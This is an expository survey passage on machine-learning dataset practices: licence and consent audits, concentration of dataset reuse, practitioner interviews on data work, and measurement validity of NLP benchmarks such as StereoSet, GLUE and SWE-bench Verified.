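Hugging Face showed no licence for 69% of the datasets. Mahari and colleagues reduced that share to 31% by tracing the datasets to their sources. They classed 432 datasets as limited to non-commercial or academic use, but Hugging Face labelled 122 of these as open to commercial use. Uploaders had often copied the software's licence by mistake. Some of the 432 classifications are debatable because the team counted text generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial. OpenAI's terms forbid using such text to build competing models,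 but those terms may not bind people who received it from someone else. The team released its corrected records with a tool that filters datasets by licence and summarises their origins.

A dataset's licence doesn't settle whether the writers of the original texts agreed to their use. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined 14,000 of the websites behind the corpora C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. The file has no legal force, but the main search engines respect it. The researchers used an internet archive to retrieve monthly copies of these files and the sites' terms of service, covering 2016 to April 2024.

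In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three corpora came from sites that completely blocked at least one AI organization's crawler. By April 2024 this had risen to 5% to 7%, and to 20% to 33% for the largest sites. The rise began just after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers names that websites could block. News sites blocked the most. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, and they often contradicted the same site's robots.txt.

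These refusals affect what people can collect from now on. They don't show that C4's makers ignored anyone's wishes, because C4 dates from 2019. A site also counts as restricted here even if it blocks only one company. Among C4's largest sites, those blocking OpenAI held 26% of the text, while those blocking Meta held 4%. Those blocking Common Crawl, which many academic researchers depend on, held 13%.

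### Data that outsiders can't inspect

Audits concentrate on famous, open datasets. Researchers have examined C4 at least three times, according to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025). OpenAI made a similar collection from 41 editions of Common Crawl to train GPT-3, but did not release it. Audits of public datasets can't show how well companies clean their private data. Companies may do it better than C4's makers did, since they can spend more, or worse, since nobody will check.

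Audits also tend to come too late, after models have been trained on the data. OpenAI used a faulty filter that left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training data. Its researchers discovered the fault only after training, and because retraining the model would have cost too much, they estimated the effect on its scores instead.

People increasingly download models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed model downloads from Hugging Face and found that the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. These figures cover only models released for download, so they exclude closed systems such as ChatGPT.

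Some developers, such as the makers of the open language model OLMo, describe their data sources and filters in considerable detail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes turning such descriptions into a standard log that software can read, with an entry for each source, filter and decision to allow an exception.

Lawsuits have forced some companies to open their records, though mainly to their opponents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over twenty million anonymized conversations under court protection. Those are chats with users, not training data. In Britain, the photo agency Getty largely lost its main claim over the training of an image generator because it couldn't show that the training happened there.

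Cryptography may eventually offer another way to audit training data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites proposals that would let a company prove statistical facts about its training data without revealing the texts. Such a proof could confirm, for example, what share of the data is English, but it would be less useful for finding problems nobody had thought to check for, such as thousands of duplicated novels.

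## Studies of how researchers choose, reuse and value datasets

By 2020, critics auditing individual datasets had found similar faults in so many that some began to study which datasets researchers choose, what they reuse them for, and how much credit they give to the people who make them.

In their survey, Paullada and colleagues argue that fixing datasets one by one will fail as long as researchers define progress mainly by scores on datasets. When a team finds a shortcut in a benchmark and releases a harder version, other teams need a high score on the new version to publish. They keep whatever raises the score, including any new shortcut, until somebody exposes that one too. Paullada and colleagues call this "dataset whack-a-mole". One of their examples is VQA-CP, the repaired benchmark on which a program could do well by guessing.

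Paullada and colleagues add that repairing a dataset is useful only if its task is worth testing. They would prefer datasets that researchers build with subject experts and keep in their original context. Such datasets would cost more and therefore be smaller. Paullada and colleagues would welcome the smaller size because it would encourage methods that don't need enormous amounts of data.

The criticism by Paullada and colleagues slightly understates the value of these repairs. Models trained on the filtered version of SNLI did better on a separate test, and contrast sets revealed failures that ordinary scores had not shown. But neither repair changed what a researcher needs to publish, which is their main objection.

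### An IQ ranking as a benchmark

A dataset can also make a doubtful task look legitimate, and Paullada and colleagues give an example from GermEval, a series of competitions for systems that process German. Johannßen, Biemann and colleagues (*GermEval 2020 Task 1*, 2020) organised a competition in which teams had to predict how university applicants ranked by school grades and IQ scores, using only short texts the applicants had written.

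The texts came from an admissions test at the Nordakademie, a private university in northern Germany. Applicants looked at ambiguous drawings and answered questions such as who the main person was and what that person was feeling. Psychologists search these answers for unconscious motives, such as a desire for power or achievement. The dataset covers 2,595 applicants, who each wrote 30 answers averaging about 15 words.

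The organisers made the gold labels by putting each applicant's grades and IQ scores on a common scale, adding them up and sorting the applicants by the total. They scored each system by the correlation between its ranking and theirs, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Two teams entered. The organisers described the task as solvable, and the best system reached 0.37, so its predictions accounted for about 14% of the variation in the ranking (0.37² ≈ 0.14).

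A correlation of 0.37 is weak evidence that a fifteen-word answer reveals intelligence. The total included school marks in German, so part of the correlation could come from systems detecting good spelling. Paullada and colleagues object that, by publishing texts with a ranking to predict, the organisers suggested that short answers contain enough information to predict IQ, and that IQ is a valid and relevant thing to measure about a person. A team can enter without believing either claim, but any score above the baseline makes both look more plausible.

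The organisers announced the task in December 2019 as the "Prediction of Intellectual Ability and Personality Traits from Text". Jacob Eisenstein, an NLP researcher, replied that there was considerable evidence of racial bias in American IQ tests. Emily Bender, a co-author of Paullada's survey, asked when and why anyone would want to predict IQ scores from text. The organisers soon renamed the task "Classification and Regression of Cognitive and Motivational Style from Text", though the ranking still combined grades and IQ scores.

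Johannßen, Biemann and Scheffer (2020) defend the research in *Ethical considerations of the GermEval20 Task 1*. They agree that IQ tests can be biased, and hope that answers about drawings might one day replace them. In their description of the task, the organisers add that the applicants had consented, that nobody should build an automatic admissions filter from the results, and that the ranking is "utterly artificial", since the university doesn't rank applicants this way. These are reasonable answers to worries about misuse, but they do less to justify the ranking task, because a system that learned to reproduce IQ scores would also reproduce their biases.

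### Measuring how unevenly researchers use datasets

Examples like GermEval can't show how common a habit is. Koch and colleagues tried to measure dataset reuse across all of machine learning with data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to their tasks and datasets. Volunteers and researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory maintained the catalogue, which has since closed. Koch and colleagues downloaded it in June 2021 and grouped the papers into task communities, such as everyone working on sentiment analysis. Their main analysis covered the 133 largest communities, with 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets.

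They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. If a community uses n datasets, xᵢ is the number of times it uses dataset i, and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset, then

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

The coefficient is 0 if a community uses all its datasets equally often, and it approaches 1 as one dataset takes all the uses.

If a community uses four datasets 97, 1, 1 and 1 times, the popular dataset differs from each of the others by 96. The sum counts each of these three pairs twice, so the numerator is 6 × 96 = 576. The average is 25 uses, so the denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, and G is 0.72. That seems low for a community that uses one dataset almost exclusively, because with n datasets G can never exceed (n − 1)/n, which is 0.75 here. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying G by n/(n − 1), which raises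 the result to 0.96.

By 2020 the median community had a corrected coefficient of 0.60. A community that used four datasets 60, 25, 10 and 5 times would have the same coefficient. Koch and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that controlled for community size and age. For a community of average size and age, it predicted that the coefficient would rise by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. They found the same trend with a measure based on entropy.

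In *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), an interview with the news site AIhub, Bernard Koch described this as communities using fewer and fewer datasets. The Gini coefficient doesn't establish that. If a community uses four datasets 25 times each, its coefficient is 0. If its members then release four more datasets and use each once, the coefficient rises to 0.53, although the community still relies equally on its original four and has more to choose from. The entropy measure reacts in the same way. Some of the rise may therefore come from new datasets that hardly anyone adopted rather than from a shrinking selection.

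In the catalogue as a whole, 3,760 datasets had fewer than five papers each, while eight had more than 500. Two of those eight, the Penn Treebank and SQuAD, were language datasets.

The catalogue was also incomplete. Koch and colleagues checked it against ten leading conferences and found that it contained 59% of the conferences' papers, which had received 89% of the citations. Coverage rose from 39% of papers in 2015 to 69% in 2020, so the papers from the early years are a more selective group than those from later years. It is hard to say how this affects the trend.

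### Borrowed datasets and the exception of NLP

Koch and colleagues also counted how often a community's papers used datasets made for other tasks. In the median community, these accounted for 57.8% of dataset uses, even though 62.5% of the distinct datasets it used were made for its own task. Image generation was an extreme case: only 7.5% of papers used a dataset designed for generating images.

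In NLP, the median community borrowed datasets from other tasks only 27.4% of the time, compared with 71.9% in computer vision, and 76% of datasets were made for the task at hand. Concentration of dataset use also rose less in NLP than elsewhere, and in some versions of the statistical model it didn't rise at all.

The lower rate of borrowing is the more robust of these two findings. When Koch and colleagues included all 269 of the catalogue's broad task communities instead of the largest 133, the median for NLP rose to 40% but stayed well below the overall figure of 69.7%, while the difference in the concentration trend was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that NLP communities may be more self-sufficient because they are larger, or because text is easier to collect and label than images. Larger NLP communities tended to borrow less and make more of their own datasets, but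 these correlations were weak and not statistically significant. They left the question open, and Koch told AIhub that none of them worked in NLP.

The catalogue doesn't distinguish between two kinds of borrowing. Researchers may adapt old material to a new task by adding labels, or they may reuse a dataset unchanged.

Paullada and colleagues describe a dataset that was reused, unchanged, for purposes far from its original one. The US National Institutes of Health collected health data from the Akimel O'odham, an Indigenous community in Arizona with a high rate of diabetes. The data were later added to the Irvine machine learning collection that Aha had started, and researchers used them thousands of times as a practice problem for algorithms that had nothing to do with diabetes. Drawing on work by the historian Joanna Radin, Paullada and colleagues note that taking part in research had not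 significantly reduced obesity or diabetes in the community.

Popular datasets also come from few institutions. Koch and colleagues assigned each dataset to the institution of its paper's last author, and found that twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Under looser rules for counting a use, nine did, led by Princeton, Stanford and Microsoft. Most of these institutions owe their position to one or two very popular datasets, according to Koch's interview, so the figure partly reflects the concentration of use on a few datasets. Crediting only the last author's institution also hides collaborations.

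Koch and colleagues worry that a few rich institutions can steer research in this way, because datasets help determine which questions people work on. They acknowledge that they have no data on whether this happens.

### Why data work gets little attention

Counting how often datasets are used can't explain why researchers would rather reuse one than make or improve one. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people who build AI systems, for about 75 minutes each, between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. All worked on applications where mistakes can hurt people, such as medical diagnosis, lending and road safety.

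The researchers looked for data cascades, their term for problems in data that cause further problems later. In one case, developers had trained systems to detect eye disease on clean images, and the systems failed in use when the images had specks of dust. In another, a team in India predicted where poachers would strike. Rangers told the team that the locations were wrong, and most poaching attacks turned out to be missing from the data. Following the predictions could have drawn patrols away from places that needed them.

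Almost all the practitioners (92%) had experienced at least one data cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The most common kind (54.7%) came from contact with the physical world, such as wind moving a traffic camera. The second most common (43.4%) came from developers making decisions about data in fields they didn't know well enough. Poor documentation between organisations caused cascades for 20.8%, some of whom had to throw away whole datasets. The slowest cascades took two or three years to appear.

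Practitioners blamed this neglect mainly on incentives. New models led to publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to measure and brought little credit. Clients expected impressive results but didn't want to pay for careful collection and labelling. Training was another problem, because university courses used clean, ready-made datasets, while 74% of the practitioners had to collect data from scratch at work.

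The 92% figure is not an estimate for the AI industry, because Sambasivan and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and personal contacts, chose fields in which data are scarce, and relied on what people remembered. Some cascades would also happen in a field that valued data highly, for example when wind moves a camera. The interviews are better evidence about incentives, because people in different countries and jobs described similar incentives.

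Only five of the 53 interviewees worked on language. But Alex Wang, who helped create GLUE, a benchmark that combines several tests of English into one score, told other interviewers much the same thing about NLP.

### Asking the people who made the datasets

Denton and colleagues had called for such interviews in 2020 as part of a "genealogy" of datasets, a term they took from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who traced how practices that now seem natural came about. Researchers would read the papers that introduced a dataset to see which reasons its makers gave and which they left out. They would also interview the makers and others who worked on it, use citations to trace how it became an authority, and observe how laboratories collect and label data today.

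Denton and colleagues compare benchmark datasets to the fruit fly. Biologists chose the fly partly because it is cheap and easy to handle, and it then came to stand in for more complicated organisms. A genealogy is meant to recover the choices behind a dataset so that people can dispute them. The paper presents a plan and no findings. Denton and co-author Alex Hanna also co-wrote Paullada's survey and Koch's study, so the three works are not independent.

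For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators between July and September 2022. They had contacted 47, chosen mainly by how often other researchers cited their datasets. The datasets included GLUE, C4 and a later version of SQuAD. Orr and Crawford give their practical advice in a second paper based on the same interviews, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

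C4's blocklist, which removed many harmless pages, was a public list of bad words. One of the dataset's creators said the team left the list unchanged because editing it would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into the data. The creator now considers the filter "very poor and boneheaded", but it seemed acceptable at the time because benchmarks rarely mention sex, so losing those pages probably wouldn't hurt the model's scores. The team judged a decision about what a model would read by its likely effect on benchmarks, which Paullada and colleagues had warned against. The creator also said that none of the nine people on the project was "the dataset person".

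The creators also described how researchers choose among existing datasets. Wang said that people regarded highly cited ones as "implicitly community vetted". TweetEval, a benchmark assembled from older collections of tweets, didn't check those collections for bias because most had already been published. Amir Zamir, who had created two image and video datasets, said that reviewers expect researchers to test on the same benchmarks as earlier papers, so outdated datasets keep gaining citations. A highly cited dataset is widely known, but the people who know it may each have assumed that someone else had examined it.

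Reviewers can also discourage authors from disclosing a dataset's flaws. Zamir said that authors who list them risk rejection, because reviewers copy the list into their reports. If that is common, it works against datasheets and data statements, which ask authors for such a list.

Dataset creators have little influence over how their data is used once it is public. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *Building Better Datasets*, report that all the creators had seen people use their data in unexpected ways. Sentiment researchers had used product reviews meant for recommendation systems, and others had used tests of language understanding to evaluate text generation. Julian McAuley, who collected reviews from Amazon's website, received questions from people at Amazon, who were probably using the public dataset while they waited for permission to use their own company's data.

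The most direct advice from the interviews is to make the dataset you need. Max Harper, who worked on a collection of film ratings, thought that too many researchers depended on whatever they could find online. Interviewees also advised inspecting data by hand and expecting the first version to be wrong. Chandra Bhagavatula, who worked on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, described a drawback of automatic filtering. The filter was designed to select difficult examples, but it also tended to select mislabelled ones, because a wrong label is hard to predict.

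These 18 people aren't typical. They made unusually successful datasets, and most worked at universities, since company employees were generally reluctant to talk. Their accounts may also be neater than what happened. The account of C4 is fairly credible, though, because it doesn't flatter the person who gave it.

### The case for using the same few datasets

Concentration, like the use of shared test sets in general, can be defended because it makes results comparable. Koch and colleagues accept this and call some concentration "necessary and healthy", partly because a community has to study a benchmark closely to find out whether it is good. For example, several teams found the annotation artefacts in SNLI while working on the same popular dataset. Some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are also available to only a few institutions.

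Heavy reuse has also done less damage than feared, since models kept roughly the same ranking when researchers rebuilt the test sets of image benchmarks. Koch told AIhub that the study measured only the risk, not whether concentration was distorting progress or causing harm.

But those rebuilt test sets were made with the same procedure as the originals, so they could reveal only overfitting to particular examples, and not whether the original dataset suited its task. If most of a community uses one dataset that represents the task badly, the scores are comparable but all mislead in the same direction.

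Comparability also doesn't explain why communities borrow so many datasets from other tasks, since researchers can compare methods just as well on a shared dataset made for their own. Koch suggested to AIhub that researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one because reviewers will take the paper more seriously. A community that agreed on two or three well-chosen datasets would lose little comparability and would be less exposed to the faults of any one.

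Giving dataset makers more credit may not be enough to get researchers to use a wider range of datasets. Koch and colleagues praise NeurIPS for opening a separate track in 2021 for papers about datasets and benchmarks. But they also want substantial funding for institutions with fewer resources, because communities were already making datasets that few people used. They would also like researchers to explain why the dataset they chose suits their task, which would take almost no effort.

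*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens*, by Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, draws on archivists' long experience of deciding what to keep. It turns the principles of data curation into a scoring guide and applies the guide to 25 machine learning datasets. Curators follow written policies on what to keep and discard, while machine learning researchers often present a dataset's size as an achievement. The guide was difficult to apply, partly because the two fields use the same terms with different meanings.

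Koch's figures stop in 2020, before most of today's benchmarks for chatbots and AI agents existed. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) covers more recent benchmarks, but it counts what they test rather than how much they are used. A language model read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks and recorded whether each benchmark tested any of six features of work inside an organisation, such as needing somebody else's approval or relying on information that colleagues hold. Only 23% tested any of them, according to their papers. The share grew from one of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026.

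Their sample also allows a rough check on whether people adopt new benchmarks. It combines three lists: 106 benchmarks from two public indices, 166 that at least two of five leading AI companies had reported for their main models, and 321 from conference papers that had won awards or prominent places on the programme. The lists have 593 entries but only 522 different benchmarks, so at most 71 of the conference benchmarks can be on another list, and at least 250 are on neither of the other two. Some of these had probably come out too recently for companies to adopt them, and academic researchers may use others heavily. Still, an award from a leading conference does not seem to guarantee that these companies will use a benchmark.

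## Do benchmarks measure what they claim? Measurement theory from 2019

Researchers who choose a benchmark for its fame still have to assume it measures what its makers claim. Social scientists have struggled with this problem for decades because they can't directly observe intelligence, democracy or social class. Starting in 2019, some computer scientists borrowed their methods.

### From a concept to a score

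They borrowed a framework from political science. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) describe four levels from an idea to a number. The first is the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word such as "democracy". The second is the systematised concept, or construct, which is the meaning a researcher chooses and spells out. The third is the procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores. A measurement is valid if people can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the systematised concept.

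People easily confuse arguments about what a concept means with arguments about whether it is measured correctly. Some political scientists think that a country either is or isn't a democracy, while others think that it can be more or less democratic. Adcock and Collier consider both views plausible, so better scoring wouldn't settle the disagreement. Evidence can, however, settle whether a particular index scores countries correctly under one of these views.

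*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this way of thinking to computer science. One of its examples is software that selects American patients for extra-care programmes. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicts who will cost the most. People who have trouble getting care cost less, however ill they are. When Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one such system, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Checking only how well the software predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

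Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapted the four levels to generative AI. They call the third level the measurement instruments, which include classifiers, annotation guidelines and rules for combining scores. They also add a step called interrogation, in which researchers look for evidence that each level accurately reflects the one before it. In their view, machine learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. This leaves the concept's definition implicit in the data and code, where subject experts who don't program can't easily dispute it.

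For example, reading comprehension as a background concept includes following a recipe, noticing that a narrator is lying and working out what a contract allows. A team might narrow it to the ability to answer questions about what happened in a short personal story, in what order and why, using only the story. The team must also decide how these parts combine, such as whether a system that is good at the order of events but very poor at the reasons for them counts as half competent. The instrument is then a set of stories, multiple-choice questions, gold labels and a scoring rule. The measurement might be a system's score of 80% correct.

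Each link can fail separately. The definition may leave out something essential, such as noticing what a writer implies. The questions may not fit the definition, for instance if a system can answer them without the story. The stories may all come from one website and be unlike stories elsewhere. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) discusses a real benchmark of this kind, Cosmos. Its task is multiple-choice reading comprehension, but it measures accuracy on one sample of English personal narratives. The paper argues that benchmark makers can't prove that a benchmark matches its task and can only try to strengthen the connection.

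### Kinds of evidence for validity

Adcock and Collier found 37 different adjectives that scholars had attached to the word "validity". They recommend treating validation procedures as sources of evidence about a single property, validity. Jacobs and Wallach use seven kinds of evidence, and the table shows each one applied to the invented reading test.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | A possible check on the reading test |
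|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the test and its scores look plausible | Ask teachers to read the questions and the results |
| Content | Whether the test covers the whole construct and nothing else | Ask reading specialists whether any type of question is missing or needs outside knowledge |
| Convergent | Whether scores agree with those from other validated measures of the construct | Compare the results with those of a validated test that requires written answers |
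| Discriminant | Whether scores partly reflect some other construct | Check that they don't simply follow scores on a general knowledge quiz |
| Predictive | Whether scores predict related things outside the test | See whether high-scoring systems make fewer mistakes when summarising letters |
| Hypothesis | Whether scores support what researchers already believe about the construct | Check that systems do worse when the story's sentences are in random order |
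| Consequential | What happens when people use the test | See whether developers neglect kinds of reading that it omits |

Researchers also need to check reliability. Many American school districts rate teachers with statistical models based on changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching rarely improves that much in a year, so the change in his score probably reflected something other than his teaching.

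Convergent evidence, or agreement between a new test and an established one, is hard to interpret. A new test is suspect if it disagrees with the established one but may be unnecessary if it agrees perfectly. Agreement also proves little if both tests have the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software meant to predict whether defendants will commit another crime, which counts arrests instead of crimes. Two such programs could agree closely while both missing crimes that never led to an arrest. Jacobs and Wallach therefore treat validity as a matter of degree, and Wallach and colleagues add that researchers must check it again whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

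### A stereotype about Norwegian salmon

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, applied this approach to four benchmarks for stereotypes. Two of them, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, measure how often a language model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped text than to an alternative, and their makers regard 50% as ideal. The other two, Winogender and WinoBias (the sentences Zhao's team wrote in 2018), test whether gender stereotypes about occupations affect how a system interprets pronouns.

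One StereoSet item begins "I really like Norweigan [sic] salmon" and offers two possible next sentences. In the supposed stereotype, an exchange student is the star of the art shows and plays, and in the supposed anti-stereotype, the student is the star of the football team. StereoSet classifies this as a test about race, but Norwegian is a nationality, the opening is about a fish, and neither continuation has anything to do with the opening. It is hard to say what a preference for either one would reveal about a model.

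Four of the researchers compiled a list of faults and looked for them in a random sample of 100 items from each dataset, except Winogender, where they checked all 120.

| Benchmark | Items without any listed fault | Items with no fault or only basic ones, such as bad grammar |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, choice of words | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, choice of next sentence | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
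| WinoBias, solvable from grammar | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, needs world knowledge | 22% | 28% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

Correcting the basic mistakes would fix few of the items. Many of the other faults suggest that the makers hadn't decided what a stereotype is. StereoSet, for example, tests whether a model prefers "caring" or "mean" as a description of a mother. Blodgett and colleagues point out that the harmful belief is that mothers are more caring than fathers, which the item can't test because it never mentions fathers. Some other "stereotypes" are true, such as the statement that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. A good model should presumably assign a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one, so 50% is the wrong target for such items.

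The two benchmarks about occupations did better, perhaps because their makers had a narrower construct and wrote the sentences themselves instead of relying on crowd workers. The standard was strict, since a single fault disqualified an item. Blodgett and colleagues also examined the items and not models' answers, so we don't know how much the faults change the scores. But with so few sound items, a StereoSet score is poor evidence about stereotyping unless other evidence supports it.

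### Benchmarks for general ability

Raji and colleagues challenged benchmarks with much broader constructs, comparing them to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, a hall for tall things, and a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

GLUE was designed to measure general language understanding. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, got 30 proposals and narrowed them down mainly for practical reasons, such as licences, awkward formats and whether existing systems already did too well. Nearly all the tasks they chose involve classifying an English sentence or pair of sentences, and none tests pragmatics, which includes what speakers imply without stating it. Even so, when Microsoft's DeBERTa model beat the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, in January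 2021, the company called this an important milestone toward general AI.

Averaging scores over several tasks is also a problem because it treats a percentage point as equally valuable in each. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who noted that 80% accuracy might be good enough for identifying irises, but that people choosing mushrooms to eat may want at least 99%.

Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, since every dataset is finite and reflects a particular context. Finite size does not by itself rule this out, because pollsters can describe millions of voters after questioning a thousand drawn from a defined population. The better objection is that GLUE's makers had no such population of language tasks to sample from. Raji and colleagues would reserve benchmarks for specific, practical tasks. To study broader abilities, they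 suggest methods such as systematic sets of test cases, error analysis, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

### What a good benchmark needs

Bowman and Dahl agreed with much of the criticism but wanted to fix ordinary benchmarks, in which training and test examples come from the same source. In 2021 they believed no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four of their criteria: validity, reliable labels, enough examples to detect real differences, and no reward for harmful biases.

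They want a valid benchmark to cover the full range of language in its domain, test every ability the task requires, and contain too few artefacts for a system to do well by exploiting them. This is difficult for reading comprehension because most passages don't come with questions. The questions people ask an existing product depend on what they think it can answer. Experts tend to ask about whatever they study, and crowd workers write many easy, repetitive questions.

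Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial filtering, the method used to build SWAG, because it can remove all the examples that test a skill the filtering model already has. A new model can also rank first by making different mistakes from the filtering model, even if it makes just as many.

Their example of an unreliable label is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some officials have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. If a benchmark has many such questions, a model can learn from the training data how annotators usually answer. It may then outscore every individual person, since people give their own opinions rather than predict the majority's. Researchers could mistake this for superhuman understanding.

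The number of examples matters more as systems improve. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does a rise from 98% to 98.1%. Under typical conditions, a few thousand examples are enough to detect the first improvement. Bowman and Dahl estimate that the second takes about a hundred times as many, which is probably too high. The number needed is roughly proportional to

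p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the accuracy and d is the difference to be detected. By this formula the second improvement needs about 12 times as many examples, because accuracy varies less between samples when it is close to 100%. A test set of 3,000 examples would still have to grow to about 37,000.

To discourage bias, they suggest adding separate bias tests to ordinary benchmarks. Blodgett and colleagues found faults in such tests the same year, which is a reason to validate them before using them.

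### Disagreement about the tasks themselves

A benchmark can't satisfy everyone if people disagree about its task. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Daumé and colleagues (2023) asked 46 NLP practitioners, mostly academic researchers, to rate from 1 to 6 how clearly and consistently their field defined eight common tasks. Natural language inference and sentiment analysis scored lowest, with ratings from 2 to 6 for both. Machine translation scored higher, but respondents had a low opinion of its metrics. Subramonian and colleagues take this as evidence that practitioners disagree both about what a task is and about how to measure success at it.

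The survey was small and asked people how clear they thought the definitions were without collecting the definitions, so the researchers also read the papers behind popular benchmarks. Two teams that built summarisation benchmarks both said they were testing language understanding. One also wanted to test whether systems could use new wording, and the other whether they had knowledge from outside the benchmark, but a system could be good at one of these and bad at the other.

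Benchmarks can also change what people mean by a task. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that "question answering" used to mean finding information to answer open-ended questions, and that SQuAD led researchers to think of it as answering questions about a given passage. If so, SQuAD is a good test of question answering partly because it changed what the term means.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

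*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how often the makers of benchmarks for large language models deal with these problems. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 and a language model narrowed them to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445.

One reviewer answered a set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into standard categories. Reviewers coded 46 of the papers twice. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.524, so the percentages are approximate.

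Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Reusing old tests can cause subtle problems with content. Some benchmarks take their questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

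This review's figures don't support the verdict of *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), which cites it when calling many benchmarks "largely useless, misleading". Jacobs and Wallach think researchers can measure a contested construct if they state which understanding of it they are using, and Bean and colleagues also advise stating a definition. Many of the papers with contested definitions may have done so. The 21.8% of papers with no definition are a clearer failure. A benchmark may also be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity. But the reviewers accepted some fairly weak evidence, such as authors' suggestions that their design captured users' intentions better, so 53.4% may be too high.

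Dataset makers can be equally vague about their data. In another paper titled *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their makers presented as more diverse. Depending on the dataset, "diverse" could refer to weather, clothing, verbs or ethnicity, and only 52.9% of the datasets came with an explicit reason for needing diverse data.

### Estimating abilities from many benchmarks

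Ryan Kearns, who worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, also tried to measure construct validity statistically in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), which appeared online in February 2026. The idea is that if many benchmarks test mathematical reasoning, combining them should give a better estimate of that ability than any one of them.

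Psychologists infer abilities from test scores with latent factor models, which explain many scores by a few hidden abilities plus measurement error. When researchers apply these models to language models' benchmark scores, the main "ability" they find is mostly a proxy for model size, because size predicts performance so strongly. Computer scientists extract abilities from benchmark scores with a method based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size. This method ignores measurement error, and the abilities it finds also mostly track size.

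Kearns combined the latent factor model with the scaling-law method. In the new model, a language model's size affects its abilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some measurement error. Kearns fitted the new model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large collection of benchmark scores. It fitted the results better than the latent factor model did on measures that favour simpler explanations, and it predicted performance on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did.

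Better prediction is useful evidence of validity, but it can't show what the hidden abilities are. Averaging over benchmarks removes only the errors that differ between them. If memorised answers raise scores on all the mathematics benchmarks, the estimate of mathematical ability will partly reflect memory. Researchers still have to define mathematical reasoning and compare the estimate with evidence from outside the benchmarks.

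### When a benchmark stops being informative

A benchmark can work well for years and then fail for the newest models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model tries to fix each problem, and automatic tests check the result. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a checked subset of an older benchmark, and AI companies soon began reporting scores on it whenever they launched a leading model.

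In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to switch to another benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed to see whether the models or the tasks were at fault. In at least 59.4% of these, faulty tests rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so a model that always wrote working code could score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that training data increasingly contained the problems and their solutions, so a model could score higher by remembering the original fix. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

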